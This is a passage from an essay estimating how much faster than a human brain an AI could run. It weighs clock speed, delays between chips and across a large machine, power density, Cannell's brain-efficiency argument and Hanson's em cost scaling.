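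Defenders of the clock-speed argument reply that the number of operations in a neuron matters less than how many must happen one after another. Multiplying two decimal numbers takes around eight ticks, so several multiplications in a row fit easily within 1,000 ticks. This is a fair answer to the objection that neurons are complicated, but communication also takes time. At a billion ticks per second, 1,000 ticks last one microsecond, and a message over a modern link takes half of that. By this reckoning, an AI could run 10,000 times faster than a human only if its links have almost no other delays and it needs no more than one exchange for every 10 milliseconds of human time.

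### A separate circuit for every connection

One commenter on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed avoiding most of the delay by building a dedicated multiplier for every parameter, and expected this to make an AI about a million times faster than a brain. A network the size of GPT-3 would need 175 billion multipliers, which the commenter put at about 310,000 times as many as an H100 has. That figure appears to use the H100's rating for calculations that skip zeros. Using its rating for calculations that include zeros doubles the figure to about 620,000.

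Erdil objected that such a machine would be too large for signals to cross in time. With 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a much larger network, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes roughly three microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the whole machine could complete at most about 300,000 synchronised steps per second. The engineer replied that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of chips that didn't have to share one clock. Each chip could then run at full speed, but Erdil pointed out that results would still take just as long to travel between distant chips. Fast links and a layout that kept most messages local would reduce the delay.

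### Power density

Supporters of the clock-speed argument also cite power density. The brain releases about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. A desktop processor releases about 100 watts per square centimetre, or 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre if the chip is a millimetre thick. Engineers can often use extra power to raise clock speed, so this 100,000-fold difference suggests that silicon could run the brain's computations much faster once someone knows how to program them.

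However, chips use more power than a brain for the same computation. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, H100s and their cooling use about 280 times as much power as the brain does. Silicon's advantage per cubic centimetre is therefore 100,000 times in power but only about 360 times in computation, before counting the space for memory, cables and cooling. That leaves room for silicon to run faster than a brain, but it doesn't remove the delay between chips.

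Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow because its power is limited. He calculates that transistors could switch millions of times per second even at the brain's very low voltages, so slow components don't fully explain its speed. A computer as efficient as the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's top speed of 1,000 steps per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. If the fastest version were the size of a brain, its surface would be far hotter than the sun's. Cannell thinks that with only 10 watts available, a huge, slow memory is more useful than a small, fast one.

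An AI company doesn't have to work within 10 watts. Data centres already supply tens of megawatts, and the 3,371 H100s in the estimate for k = 1,000 would use 4.7 megawatts. The company can also spread the heat over a large building, though signals then have to travel further.

### How cost grows with speed

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated people, or ems. He expects the cost of running an em to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because computers can divide the brain's work among many processors. An hour of thought would then cost about the same at any speed in that range. Above the range, whose upper limit he calls the "top cheap speed", cost would rise faster than speed. He expects typical ems to run about 1,000 times faster than humans.

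For an AI with a small memory, cost in the H100 estimates is proportional to speed, as in Hanson's account, at least until delay between chips becomes important. For an AI that stores 100 terabytes, the rent stays the same from k = 1 to k = 42 and then becomes proportional to speed. A buyer who had already paid for the memory would therefore have a strong reason to run the AI at dozens of times human speed.

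Hanson's typical speed of 1,000 times human speed is harder to reach. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, as in most of the simulations above, the AI would have to complete each step in 0.1 microseconds, a fifth of the delay of a single modern link. Renting more H100s wouldn't help. The owner would need chips and links with much shorter delays, or an algorithm that takes longer steps.

The value of extra speed also depends on the work. The engineer who proposed dedicated multipliers noted that robots can't move and cameras can't collect light a million times faster, and expected research to hit physical limits at much lower speeds. An AI proving a theorem could use nearly all of a thousandfold speed-up. If a research project takes one day of thinking and nine days of waiting for an experiment, the same speed-up shortens it from ten days to just over nine.
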